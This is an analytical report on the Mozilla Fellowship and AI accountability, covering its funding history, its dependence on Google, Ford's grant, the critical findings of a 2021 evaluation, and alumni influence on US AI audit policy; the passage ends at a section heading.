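# The Mozilla Fellowship and AI accountability: its influence and its critics

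## What the fellowship is and who pays for it

The Mozilla Fellowship pays technologists, researchers and advocates to spend about a year on a project concerning technology and the public interest. The Mozilla Foundation, a US non-profit, runs the programme. The Foundation gets much of its income from its subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. More than 200 people have held the fellowship, according to the Foundation's programme page, *Supporting tech's next leaders*. The early fellows worked mainly on the open internet, science and digital rights. In 2019 Mozilla began to direct the money towards artificial intelligence, and the fellowship began to fund work on AI accountability.

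AI accountability means making those who build or use AI systems explain what the systems do to people and answer for it. A bank that tells a rejected borrower which factors lowered her score has explained its decision, but it answers for the decision only if a court, a regulator or public pressure can make it correct a mistake.

An audit is a structured test of an AI system, its data or its use against a stated standard. If the standard is that an applicant's name should make no difference to a hiring tool, a tester might give the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and compare the scores. A company can audit its own product. In a third-party audit, someone independent of the maker runs the test, which removes the maker's temptation to test gently and keep bad results private, but an outsider often has to work without the code or the training data. Mozilla uses the word more loosely.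 The Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* lists policy frameworks, community advocacy and teaching, as well as technical tools, under the heading "Auditing AI Systems", so a fellow's work under that heading need not include an audit.

### From newsrooms to trustworthy AI

Mozilla's first fellows worked in newsrooms. The program began in 2011, according to *Preface* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021), the opening chapter of an evaluation that Mozilla commissioned. That year, Mozilla and the Knight Foundation, a funder of journalism, placed designers and technologists at the New York Times, the Guardian, Al Jazeera and other outlets. Fellowships in science and education followed. By 2015, people inside Mozilla had conceded that journalism, education and science, however useful, were outside its mandate.

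The Ford Foundation, a large American social justice philanthropy, was then looking for a technology organisation that could help charities and campaign groups cope with digital threats. Ford and Mozilla launched the Open Web Fellows in 2015. They believed that groups fighting over internet policy had too few engineers because computer science graduates went to technology companies. The programme placed one technologist in each of six host organisations, including Amnesty International, the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Washington advocacy group Public Knowledge. The fellows worked on issues such as mass surveillance and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

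The number of applications surprised the organisers. Mozilla's *Open Web Fellows*, a report on the first year, records 553 from 87 countries for the six places. Each fellow received $60,000 in ten monthly instalments, with supplements for housing, relocation, health insurance and childcare. Ford's role extended well beyond funding, since five of the six hosts came from its own portfolio of internet-freedom organisations.

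Mozilla reorganised in 2017 and put its fellowships and its awards (grants for projects) under one director. In the 2021 evaluation, the Mozilla Foundation says it also shifted the purpose of its fellowships from strengthening host organisations to developing individual leaders, many of whom worked without a host. The Tech Policy Fellows track, which began in 2017, was meant to recruit people who had left government at the end of the Obama administration. Staff told the evaluators that the new approach attracted strong applicants, but that the programme lost track of its end goal and many of the independent fellows were better at research than at mobilising people.

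Mozilla's 2018–19 cohort shows the mixture. Its 25 fellows, appointed for terms of 10 to 12 months, included a neuroscientist building open-source laboratory hardware and a competition expert studying net neutrality enforcement in Nigeria. Ford was still involved, jointly funding the embedded fellows (those with a host) with Mozilla, according to Mozilla's list of the cohort.

Mozilla also appointed senior fellows, established experts who ran their own programmes and helped choose and guide less experienced fellows. According to the evaluation, these appointments began in 2018 with Responsible Computer Science, an effort to bring ethics into undergraduate computing courses, followed by Open Internet Engineering in 2019 and the Data Futures Lab in 2020. In 2022 Mozilla launched senior programmes for trustworthy AI and for tech policy.

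"Trustworthy AI" had by then become the Foundation's main cause. In 2019 the Foundation adopted a theory of change, a written account of how its spending should lead to AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and consumer technology built with accountability, users' agency and well-being in mind. For years, the fellowship programme's only visible internal measure had been the number of fellows, and some staff hoped the document would make the programme more disciplined.

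### How far the money moved

The spending records confirm the shift toward AI, with some qualifications. In the 2021 evaluation, the Mozilla Foundation published how much fellowship and award money went to work advancing its AI goal each year, and what share of the total that was. Dividing each sum by its share gives the approximate total for that year.

| Year | Spending that served the AI goal | Share of all fellowship and award spending | Implied total | Implied spending on everything else |
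|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.45m | 35% | about $9.9m | about $6.4m |
| 2020 | $4.48m | 63% | about $7.1m | about $2.6m |
| 2021 (part year) | $1.64m | 66% | about $2.5m | about $0.8m |

Between 2019 and 2020, Mozilla increased its AI funding by about 30%, roughly a million dollars, and cut everything else by more than half, so the total shrank by more than a quarter. The smaller total accounts for most of the rise in AI's share from 35% to 63%. If the total had stayed at its 2019 level, the $4.48 million that went to AI in 2020 would have been about 45% of it.

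The sharp drop in the 2021 figures probably does not reflect a collapse in spending. The evaluation came out on 4 October 2021, so the figures cover nine months at most, and the Foundation included them only for context. Scaled up to twelve months, they would come to about $3.3 million, still well below 2020, but this estimate is a weak guide because grants are seldom spread evenly across a year.

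The 63% covers any project that advanced the AI goal in some way, so it is the better measure of how far the programme had directed its other interests towards AI. When Mozilla's staff had to give each project a single primary issue, trustworthy AI accounted for 21% of the money in 2020, up from nothing in 2015. This lower figure is the better measure of spending on AI itself, and comes to about $1.5 million if both percentages refer to the same $7.1 million. A project on digital inclusion that touched on automated decisions, for example, could count towards the 63% but not the 21%.

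Both percentages combine fellowships with awards and leave out projects tied to sponsorship, so neither shows how much fellows received for AI work. Later totals are larger but use a different measure. *Financing an Open Internet*, by Muhlheim and Plohman, Mozilla's chief financial officer and chief operating officer, puts the Foundation's 2023 spending on "leadership development" at $17.2 million. That figure covers awardees as well as fellows, and subjects from climate justice to art, but it does suggest that the contraction of 2020 did not last.

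### The 2025 and 2026 cohorts

The fellowship is now smaller than in 2018 and more widely spread around the world. The programme page lists eleven fellows for 2025, nine of them in Africa, Latin America or Asia. An earlier list, in the Mozilla Foundation's *People-powered action*, also included Christo Buschek of Austria.

For 2026, Mozilla sought up to ten fellows for 12-month projects in two tracks. Embedded fellows work on a problem identified by a host organisation and receive $100,000, made up of a $75,000 stipend and a $25,000 project budget. Independent fellows, whom Mozilla expects to have a stronger record, design their own projects without a host and receive $125,000, made up of a $100,000 stipend and the same project budget. Seven organisations offered to host fellows, including the investigative collective Bellingcat and Instituto Fogo Cruzado, which tracks armed violence in Brazil.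 AI auditing was one of six suggested subjects. Fellows keep the rights to their work but must release code and non-confidential material under open licences.

The stipend for fellows embedded with a host works out to $6,250 a month. In 2015 it was $6,000, plus supplements for housing and family costs that are not listed in the 2026 terms. After inflation, basic pay has therefore fallen. Mozilla aims this track at people who have proved their technical ability but are not yet known across their field, and the stipend has to compete with what technology companies offer them.

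Nominations closed on 30 January 2026, and Mozilla promised to announce the appointments in June. At the end of July the programme page still showed the 2025 cohort as the latest, and in early August the call for nominations still listed the June announcement as upcoming. Mozilla does not appear to have announced a 2026 cohort since. It may have appointed fellows without publicity, delayed the cohort, or not updated its website.

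### Google's payments

The fellowship's critics worry that the whole programme depends on Mozilla's finances, which in turn depend on Google. Google pays the Mozilla Corporation to be the default search engine in Firefox, and the Corporation pays royalties to the Mozilla Foundation. The Foundation combines these royalties with donations and outside grants to pay for its programmes, including the fellowship.

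According to Muhlheim and Plohman, the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla entities in 2023, and $7.8 million from public donations, foundation grants and government funding. Royalties thus made up about 70% of the two combined. Muhlheim and Plohman also say that most of the Corporation's revenue has recently come from commercial search partnerships, and that its revenue fell in 2023 chiefly because royalties from search partners declined. The newest audited accounts are for 2024. *State of Mozilla 2025* (Mozilla, 2025), the report that accompanies them, gives $658.5 million of Firefox-related income for that year, which includes more than Google's payments.

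Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, said in SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla's open internet advocacy efforts falter* (2024) that Mozilla was "basically just living on Google's generosity". Google is Mozilla's main source of revenue and also its main competitor, through the Chrome browser. Enderle thought Mozilla would probably have to shut down unless it found other income.

An American court case has made the danger concrete. A federal trial judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but declined to ban the payments that keep Google the default on other companies' products. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government asked an appeals court to uphold the finding and reverse the decision on payments. State enforcers also want a ban, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying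 To Be Default*. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In early December, the payments were still legal and their future was undecided.

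Mozilla wants Google's payments to continue. In August it warned that without them it could have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). Mozilla has a strong incentive to emphasize the threat, but *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil* (Belfiore, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, also says that Mozilla's financial situation largely depends on the deal. This is awkward for a funder of AI accountability, because Mozilla's own report calls the concentration of AI in a few big companies dangerous, yet Mozilla has a financial interest in one of the biggest staying free to pay it.

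Mozilla's leaders could keep the fellowship going for a long time after a ban ended Google's payments. Mozilla reports about $1.4 billion in reserves and no debt, and expects to spend about $650 million across all its organisations in 2026. At that rate, the reserves would last a little over two years with no income. Ten fellowships cost at most $1.25 million, about 0.2% of the planned spending. But the leaders would be deciding whether to fund them while trying to save a browser, and the reserves back the whole group of companies, including its new investments in AI.

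### The layoffs of 2024

On 30 October 2024, Nabiha Syed, the Mozilla Foundation's executive director, told staff by email that the Foundation was closing its advocacy and global programs divisions. Mozilla confirmed that the cuts affected about 30% of the workforce but did not say how many people that was, according to *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (Darmody, 2024). SiliconANGLE estimated that 36 jobs were cut, based on a reported headcount of about 120.

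Mozilla denied that it had given up on campaigning. Its head of communications, Brandon Borrman, said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024) that advocacy was "still a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and that it was "revisiting" its approach. The Foundation could still have fewer people to do that work, which would affect fellows whose findings need a campaign behind them. None of the three reports identifies which division ran the fellowship, so it is unclear how far the cuts affected the fellowship's own staff.

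The fellowship survived, with a new cohort in 2025. In November of that year, the Mozilla Foundation launched an incubator for technology projects, some of them on AI accountability, and promised a total of $1 million to ten projects on AI and democracy, as it announced in *Good tech needs more runway* (2025). The same amount would pay for ten embedded fellowships. The Foundation still had money for AI work, but the fellowship now had to compete for it with another of the Foundation's programs.

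The Foundation closed two divisions in a year when Firefox still brought in more than $650 million and no court had stopped Google from paying Mozilla. The immediate risk to the fellowship came from a change in Mozilla's priorities, which can happen even without a loss of income.

### Ford's three million dollars

In September 2025 the Ford Foundation approved a $3 million grant to the Mozilla Foundation specifically for the fellowships, running from August 2025 to July 2028. *Core Support for the Mozilla Fellowships Program*, published by Ford, records it as core support, which normally means money for a programme as a whole instead of for a single project. The grant is one substantial piece of evidence that the fellowship's survival does not depend solely on Mozilla's own money.

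Ford's grant averages $1 million a year. Ten fellows on the 2026 terms would cost $1 million if all had hosts and $1.25 million if none did. One fellow at each of the seven hosts and three independents would cost $1.075 million. At least on paper, Ford's money could cover nearly all of what the fellows receive for three years, regardless of what an appeals court decides about Google.

Ford's entry does not show how Mozilla spends the grant. If it covers staff, travel and events, the stipends need another source of funding. The grant also isn't restricted to work on AI. Its stated purpose is to build a field of public interest technologists "advocating for an equitable and open internet", which is close to the wording of 2015. Mozilla could fully meet that purpose with a cohort that did no work on AI, so the grant makes the fellowship more secure but not its work on AI accountability.

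A programme that relies on one outside funder has also replaced one dependence with another. Ford says its grant should benefit Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Mexico, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Mozilla allowed its 2026 embedded fellows to live in any of these except Zimbabwe, and otherwise only in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the rest of the Middle East and North Africa. The overlap does not prove that Ford chose the locations, since Mozilla has its own reasons to recruit outside rich countries. But Mozilla has faced this problem before. A staff member told the evaluators that in 2016 the Foundation wanted to stop being "very funder driven" and become an equal partner in designing the work that others paid for.

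## What fellows, hosts and funders said

That remark comes from the 2021 evaluation, which is still the fullest record of what people in and around the fellowship thought of it. In November 2020 Mozilla commissioned Simply Secure, a design research non-profit now called Superbloom, to study five years of fellowships and awards. Mozilla paused most of the programmes during the study. Two outside writers, Ayana Byrd and Kenrya Rankin, then did more interviews and wrote the chapters on history and impact.

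### Who took part

The evaluators held 47 anonymous interviews, 18 of them with current or former fellows, according to Mozilla's *Evaluation Process* (2021). The other interviewees were award-holders, staff, funders and people who ran similar programmes. The groups add up to 52, the total in Byrd and Rankin's preface, so either some people belonged to two groups or the higher figure includes the later interviews. The evaluators also ran three surveys, which drew 84 responses: 62 from people who had held a fellowship or an award (43 of them fellows), seven from host organisations and 15 from the wider community around the Foundation. A staff member put the number of fellowships in those years at 200, so roughly one fellow in five replied.

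Everyone who took part in the evaluation for Mozilla's *Participant Experience* (2021) had volunteered. Mozilla's contact details for past participants were incomplete, so the evaluators could most easily reach those who had stayed in touch, and these were probably the ones who thought well of the programme. Only seven of the 49 host organisations that Mozilla lists replied, and 32 of the 47 interviewees were in North America. The evaluators had hoped to find out whether results differed between fellows with and without a host, but their sample was too small.

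The evaluators also did not compare fellows with the many applicants Mozilla had turned down. Those who narrowly missed out probably had similar skills and ambitions, so their later careers would have given some idea of what the fellows would have done without Mozilla. The evaluators therefore could not separate the fellowship's effect from Mozilla's skill in picking people who would have done well anyway.

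The evaluators were not fully independent either. Ford, the programme's co-founder, paid for the study. Superbloom discloses that it had worked with Mozilla before and that its executive director, Georgia Bullen, had mentored a 2016 fellow. Any influence from these ties would have made the evaluators more lenient, so the criticisms deserve more weight than the praise.

The study's main limitation for AI accountability is that it covers only the period from the start of 2016 to the middle of 2020. It therefore includes little more than a year of Mozilla's work on AI and none of the senior fellows in trustworthy AI and tech policy whom Mozilla appointed from 2022.

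Mozilla does not appear to have published anything as thorough since. In November 2023 it summarised the firm Maendeleo's study of the Tech and Society Fellowship, a joint programme with Ford that placed technologists in civil-society organisations in Brazil, India, Jordan, Kenya, Lebanon and Mexico. The study covered one cohort, and the full report does not appear to be public. Mozilla also reviewed its senior fellows' work in 2023, but the review lists achievements and includes no survey or criticism. J. Bob Alotta, then the Foundation's vice president for global programs, told Byrd and Rankin (2021) in *Management Response* of plans to repeat the evaluation "five years from now", but there was no sign of a repeat by early December 2026.

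### What fellows gained

Fellows valued the money most, because it let them work full time on projects that many could not otherwise have taken on. They also valued the Mozilla name. Mozilla reports that people answered emails from a Mozilla address and that some fellows felt they could reach anyone they wanted. *External Impact of F&A* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021) quotes a former fellow who had been "kind of a nobody open source contributor" before strangers around the world began to get in touch. Getting replies helps anyone who wants a company or a regulator to answer questions about an algorithm.

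The fellowship also brought people into public-interest work. One host said that its fellow, who came from commercial software, had been "just a developer" and was now "an advocate and a developer", according to Mozilla's *Host Organizations* (2021). Matt Mitchell, a 2017 fellow who had been a data journalist at the New York Times, said that the fellowship changed his life. He had already been spending his nights and weekends helping groups with digital security, and Mozilla paid him to do it full time.

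Connections with other fellows and alumni came next. Mozilla's *Program Support* (2021) reports that 38 of the 62 survey respondents (61.3%) named them as critical to their work, while 35.5% named mentorship and media connections. Mozilla's *Alumni Network and Community Building* (2021) reports that 74.4% were still in touch with other fellows or award-holders. That figure probably describes only the fellows in the survey, since it matches 32 out of 43 people but no whole number out of 62. It is also likely to be too high for fellows in general, because people who have lost touch with a network seldom answer its surveys.

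### Hosts and the wider field

Mozilla's hosts included many of the organisations that scrutinise technology companies and governments. Among them were AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, which investigates automated decision-making, the Panoptykon Foundation in Warsaw, Access Now and European Digital Rights in Brussels, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Fellows could therefore work alongside experienced campaigners. Mozilla sorted the hosts into fields such as human rights, press freedom and consumer protection. It had no field for AI, which is consistent with the programme taking up the subject late.

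Hosts gained technical skills when they and the fellow had agreed on the fellow's role. Without that agreement, some hosts treated the fellow as ordinary staff, which left little time for the project, and others assumed that an expert from Mozilla needed no guidance. Some fellows earned far more than their colleagues, and hosts sometimes gave them extra work because of this. A 2017 fellow who parted from the host on poor terms never learned what the project had achieved. Fellows also wondered who would own and govern their code after they left, a serious question for auditing tools, which can stop working when the apps and websites they examine change. For 2026, Mozilla had each host identify a problem before the fellow arrived, which should prevent some of these misunderstandings.

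The hosts urged Mozilla to favour small organisations, where a single technologist can make a large difference. Yet Byrd and Rankin's main example of a host that changed is Amnesty, a very large organisation. They report that it created a technology division working on AI worldwide after it hosted Tim Sammut, a 2015 fellow. They promise more detail about Sammut but do not give it, and they quote nobody from Amnesty. An organisation of that size might well have created the division anyway. To show that Sammut made the difference, they would have needed an account from a manager who remembered the decision, or documents from the time that mentioned his work.

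Byrd and Rankin also credit Mozilla with inspiring Ford's own technology fellowship. One of their interviewees said that Ford saw Mozilla's model working and adopted it. The timing fits, since Superbloom dates Ford's programme to 2016, a year after the Open Web Fellows began. But TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress as advisers, also began in 2015. The idea was already spreading, and Ford could have taken it from several places.

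Funders regarded Mozilla as a builder of the field. They said that working with Mozilla gave them credibility and connected them with communities they couldn't reach themselves, and they noticed that its fellows were unusually good at making contacts. This is better evidence than the Amnesty claim, because the funders were describing their own experience. However, the evaluators interviewed current and former funders of Mozilla. A foundation that had considered the programme and declined might have been less impressed.

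### The 22,000 convictions

Paola Villarreal, a self-taught systems engineer in the first cohort of Open Web Fellows, joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Boston in 2015. The ACLU had data on the over-policing of Black and Brown neighbourhoods but no way to show it visually in court. Byrd and Rankin claim that Villarreal mapped the data, that the ACLU used the map in a successful lawsuit against the Boston Police Department, and that as a result attorneys were able to commute the sentences of 22,000 wrongly imprisoned people across the United States.

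These steps do not fit together. A lawsuit against one city's police would not free prisoners in other states, and attorneys cannot commute sentences, a power that usually belongs to governors or the president. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Byrd and Rankin write that the convictions were reversed, but a commutation shortens the punishment and leaves the conviction in place.

The figure of 22,000 is close to the total in another Massachusetts case. In 2017, in *Bridgeman v. District Attorney*, prosecutors dropped more than 21,000 drug cases because a chemist at a state laboratory in Boston had tainted the evidence. The ACLU of Massachusetts helped bring the litigation, which began before Villarreal's fellowship. If the 22,000 refers to these cases, the convictions were all in Massachusetts, many of the defendants had already served their sentences, and they won because of the chemist's misconduct,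 regardless of what the map showed about policing.

Villarreal may still have helped by finding thousands of affected defendants in laboratory and court records, work that suits her skills. If she did, she deserves part of the credit, along with the lawyers who brought the case. But Byrd and Rankin do not describe any such work, and their account of what caused the outcome is not reliable evidence of the fellowship's effect.

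Neither the map nor the drug cases concerned AI, whatever her share in them. Of the four people Byrd and Rankin profile as standout examples from the fellowships and awards, only Villarreal is featured for a project that came from a fellowship. The only featured project about AI is Noah Levenson's short film on facial recognition, which he made with an award.

### Favouritism, American habits and the turn to AI

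Some fellows thought that Mozilla had favourites and suspected that personal relationships led to better opportunities. They resented the treatment of senior fellows, and some asked what senior fellows did. Mozilla's executives also had discretionary money. Because nobody explained how they allocated it, some fellows felt that they had to lobby the executives to get noticed, according to Mozilla's *Program Structure* (2021). Fellows could not easily judge whether the treatment was fair, since they did not know what Mozilla counted as success. "Do they like my project?" one 2016 fellow wondered. For the senior fellowships that began in 2022, Mozilla wrote a job description for the first time and opened up the selection process.

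Two other complaints were potentially more serious. A few fellows who tried to report harassment or discrimination did not know whether Mozilla had even received their complaints. Others felt they lacked independence as researchers, especially where their work conflicted with the Mozilla Corporation's policy positions. The evaluators give no examples, so it is unclear how often this happened or whether anyone changed a finding. Even a few cases would matter, because the programme funds scrutiny of technology companies while drawing on one company's money.

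Fellows from outside North America and Europe found the programme too American. One recalled that the rest of the cohort never met a Nigerian colleague because he could not get a visa for a conference. The same fellow asked why Mozilla could not hold a single event in Africa, Asia or South America. Some fellows struggled because they had to use personal credit cards. According to Mozilla's *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion (DEI) and Global Operations* (2021), Mozilla has since dealt with many of these practical problems, and the Tech and Society fellows reported fewer of them. The 2025 cohort, drawn mostly from Africa, Latin America and Asia, suggests that Mozilla took the criticism seriously.

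Mozilla's turn to AI in 2019 drew a similar objection. Organisations in Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa told staff that Mozilla framed AI around North American and European concerns, while they faced different problems of governance and security. Some funders pointed out that "Mozilla doesn't use AI" and found its earlier theme, the health of the internet, more distinctive. Others in the field saw the change as further "zigzagging".

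They had reason to say so. *Executive Summary* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021) counts three strategies within the period, and Mozilla says the programme had neither a vice president nor a director for about 40% of it. The charge now looks weaker when applied to AI, because Mozilla was still funding work on the subject seven years later.

### Ten months and the "cliff"

The most concrete criticism was that the fellowship was too short. Fellows in cohorts had 10 to 12 months, and many told the evaluators that they could not achieve much in that time. A 2016 fellow said that ten months had to cover settling in, doing the work, finding a place in the community, and securing the next job or grant. Fellows working with local communities felt that they had only begun their work. Conferences and travel, which fellows valued highly, also took up time.

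Fellows said they had to start planning their next step six months before the end, which in a ten-month fellowship means after month four. In the Tech and Society Fellowship, fellows and hosts spent the first three months building a relationship and working out what the host needed. A ten-month fellow with a similar start would have had about one month to focus on the work before having to plan their next step.

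Many participants described the end of the funding as a "cliff". Some fellows felt they had held a "fake job" at the host, which left them stranded when it ended. People with families or mortgages found the arrangement risky. Superbloom adds that few grants exist for people leaving such programmes, and that companies pay more and recruit harder than civil society does. Mozilla may therefore have trained experts whom the technology industry hired. The evaluators did not count how many left public-interest work.

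Short terms are a particular problem for AI accountability. A fellow might test a system and publish the results within a year, but a company or regulator may take much longer to act on them. By then, the fellow, who understands the evidence best, may be working on something else.

Participants suggested that two years might work better, with one year to build a project and begin using it and another to improve it, expand it and find out whether it had succeeded. Mozilla tried a two-year term in the Tech and Society Fellowship from 2020. Amy Raikar and Roselyn Odoyo, senior program officers who worked on it, concluded in Mozilla's *3 Things We've Learned About Unpacking Silos* that one year would not have been enough for fellows to build the necessary relationships with their hosts. Even the two-year term left open how the work would continue, and Mozilla set aside extra money for fellows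 and hosts to carry on afterwards, according to its *Fellowship Learnings*.

Their judgement is good evidence against the one-year model because Mozilla's own staff had used it for years. But the pandemic limited face-to-face meetings during this fellowship, and Mozilla's summary of the Maendeleo study also calls for better matches between fellows and hosts and more realistic expectations. Better preparation might reduce the need for a second year.

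Longer terms would also mean fewer fellows, because the money for ten one-year fellowships pays for five two-year ones. Mozilla already gave fellows outside the cohorts 12 to 24 months or more. Comparing them with fellows in the cohorts could have shown whether the extra time was worth the cost, but the evaluators had too few participants to do this.

In Mozilla's formal reply, Alotta and Hanan Elmasu, the director of fellowships and awards, promised an alumni programme, more technical staff and closer support for fellows, but did not address the question of the fellowship's length. In *Key Opportunities*, Byrd and Rankin (2021) had proposed a more modest remedy, in which each fellow would have a plan for the next stage before the funding began.

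Elmasu separately announced that applicants for the new senior fellowships could propose their own timelines. The call offered a "two-year tenure", according to ICTworks' *Apply Now*, and Mozilla's *Senior Fellows* gives 2023–2024 as the dates for several fellows. At least one, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, finished sooner. Mozilla was calling her an alumna less than 18 months after the programme began. Mozilla did not extend this flexibility to the main fellowship, and its 2026 call again asked for 12-month projects.

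Other fellowships are as short or shorter, but they have different aims. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds journalism, offers journalists ten-month AI accountability fellowships to investigate and publish stories. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, offers fellowships of about three months for people who want to try AI governance research or move into the field. Mozilla wants its fellows to complete a project, strengthen their host if they have one, and become leaders in their field, which is a lot to expect in a year.

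### The alumni programme

Mozilla did act on the lack of an alumni network. At the time of the evaluation, former fellows had only informal contacts, and staff agreed that a proper network would need enough people and money to succeed. Mozilla hired Hailey Froese as its first program officer for alumni in July 2022, according to Mozilla's *Alumni*. A newsletter, meetings at conferences and a small grants scheme followed.

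Mozilla (2024) announced the first alumni grants that January, awarding a total of $175,000 in 13 grants of between $6,000 and $15,000. Four of the projects were explicitly about AI, including an update to an online game about algorithmic bias. The grants helped alumni to work together but did little about the loss of funding when a fellowship ends. Even the largest was worth less than two and a half months of a 2026 embedded fellow's stipend, and several went to people whose original funding had ended years before.

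Mozilla then offered another $150,000, with applications due by 4 October 2024. Less than four weeks later, the Foundation announced the layoffs that closed its global programs division. Mozilla still describes the alumni programme as "in development" and the second round as closed to applications. It does not appear to have announced who received the money. An undated Mozilla job advert, reposted by the job board Tangerine Feed, lists alumni engagement among the duties of a manager who also handles the fellowship's recruitment, onboarding and delivery. If that is the current arrangement, the alumni network no longer has its own officer.

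## Where alumni went and what reached EU and US policy

Former fellows have held posts from which they could influence AI policy, and Byrd and Rankin count these careers among the programme's effects. Two of the five fellows they name as fast-rising leaders, Terah Lyons and Amba Kak, worked on technology policy in 2017. Byrd and Rankin also concede that it is hard to measure how much Mozilla contributed to any wider change when so many others work on the same problems.

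Testing whether the fellowship influenced policy through a fellow requires knowing when they held the fellowship, what they had done before, what post they took later, which policy document they might have influenced, and what record connects that document to the fellowship. A job title alone is not enough evidence. The connecting record, such as a footnote to something the fellow wrote with Mozilla funding or a legislator's account of changing a text after meeting the fellow, is usually missing.

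### Fellows who came from government

Mozilla designed its 2017 Tech Policy Fellowship for people with "deep expertise in government and Internet policy", according to Mozilla's *Increasing Momentum Around Tech Policy*. The first ten fellows had all worked for a government, and seven had recently left the US government. Cori Zarek had been deputy chief technology officer at the White House, Caroline Holland a chief counsel in the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Gigi Sohn an adviser to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Surman and Zarek wrote in *Adding More Policy Firepower to the Mozilla Network* that the fellows were continuing work they had led in government.

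Former officials often return to government when their party regains power, so even a long list of fellows in high office would be weak evidence of the fellowship's influence.

Mozilla had a more modest aim, according to its wiki page on the programme. It wanted to help people record what they had learned, stay in touch and continue their work as they left their posts. A year's pay may have kept some of them from joining a technology company, which would be a real benefit, but their CVs would not show it.

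Lists of alumni successes also go out of date quickly. In 2021 Mozilla congratulated two "Mozilla alumni", Sohn and Alan Davidson, on their nominations to senior federal posts. Davidson took office, but Sohn withdrew in 2023 after the Senate failed to confirm her.

### Terah Lyons and Amba Kak

Lyons had advised the White House on AI, robotics and drones, and helped set up its Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative. As a fellow, she studied how governments, companies, academics and civil society could share the work of governing AI. She left within months to become the first executive director of the Partnership on AI, according to Mozilla's *Plugging in on Policy*. Large technology companies founded the Partnership, a non-profit that brings companies, researchers and advocacy groups together to agree on good practice.

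Lyons's research at Mozilla was relevant to her new job, but so was her White House experience, and she had been a fellow only briefly. The Partnership's guidance is voluntary, so it cannot by itself hold a company accountable for harm. No law or regulation is known to draw on what she wrote as a fellow.

Kak joined the fellowship in September 2017 to promote net neutrality in India. She later became director of global policy at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of AI companies. In November 2021 Lina Khan appointed her a senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, which Khan chaired. Kak's FTC biography leaves out the fellowship but lists a job at Mozilla, where she helped develop its positions on net neutrality and data privacy.

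Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) reports that Khan hired two of Kak's AI Now colleagues, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, at the same time as Kak. The three researchers' shared employer and recent work on AI explain the appointments better than Kak's fellowship on Indian telecoms policy four years earlier. The fellowship may have helped Kak early in her career, but it did not give her the expertise for which Khan hired her.

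### Alan Davidson and the NTIA report

Davidson held the fellowship before he led the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. In a form for the Senate Commerce Committee, he listed three Mozilla posts: part-time tech policy fellow in 2017–18, vice president of the Mozilla Corporation in 2018–20, and part-time senior adviser to the Foundation from 2020. He took over NTIA in January 2022. Two years later the agency published a long report on AI accountability that focused on independent audits.

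Davidson already had the experience to run an agency like NTIA before the fellowship. He had opened Google's Washington policy office in 2005 and had been the first director of digital economy at the Commerce Department, NTIA's parent department. As a fellow he first planned a census of internet policy risks and then worked on training more public-interest technologists. Neither project was about auditing AI. Mozilla may have influenced him more during his two years as an executive at the company, but that would not be evidence of the fellowship's influence.

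The report's principal author was Ellen Goodman, a law professor who took leave from Rutgers to become NTIA's senior adviser for algorithmic justice, according to Rutgers Law School. She worked with an agency team for about a year, Rafei reported for the university. Davidson did not write the report, but he led the agency that commissioned it and promoted its recommendations when they came out on 27 March 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk. He deserves some credit for that, although the Biden administration was pressing agencies across the government to deal with AI.

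### What the report recommended on audits

Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, described accountability as a chain in which companies disclose information about their systems, independent evaluators use that information to test the systems, and regulators, courts or customers then impose consequences. She used "audit" only for independent evaluations, a much stricter usage than Mozilla's.

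Four of her eight recommendations bear directly on audits:

- Federal agencies should work with outside groups on guidelines for what an audit covers and who is qualified to do one.
- The government should help to provide the data, computing power, training and access to AI systems that auditors need.
- Agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where necessary, using new legal powers if existing ones fall short.
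- A federal body should be able to keep national registries of high-risk systems, of incidents in which AI caused harm, and of audits that can be made public.

Goodman wanted auditors to check, at a minimum, whether a system does what its maker claims. She also wanted them to examine the quality of the data, the company's internal controls and its disclosures to the people affected. She did not propose audits for every high-risk system at once, because the field lacked standards and qualified auditors, but she expected a legal requirement to make the field mature faster.

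The proposals drew objections from opposite sides. The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said that businesses should hire AI developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster. AI Now and two advocacy groups objected that rules built mainly on auditing strengthen the largest companies and weaken regulators. Goodman quoted their alternative, which was to make companies prove that their products are not harmful. Kak was running AI Now by then, but her connection to the report is through the institute's work and only distantly through Mozilla.

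### A footnote with a fellow's work behind it

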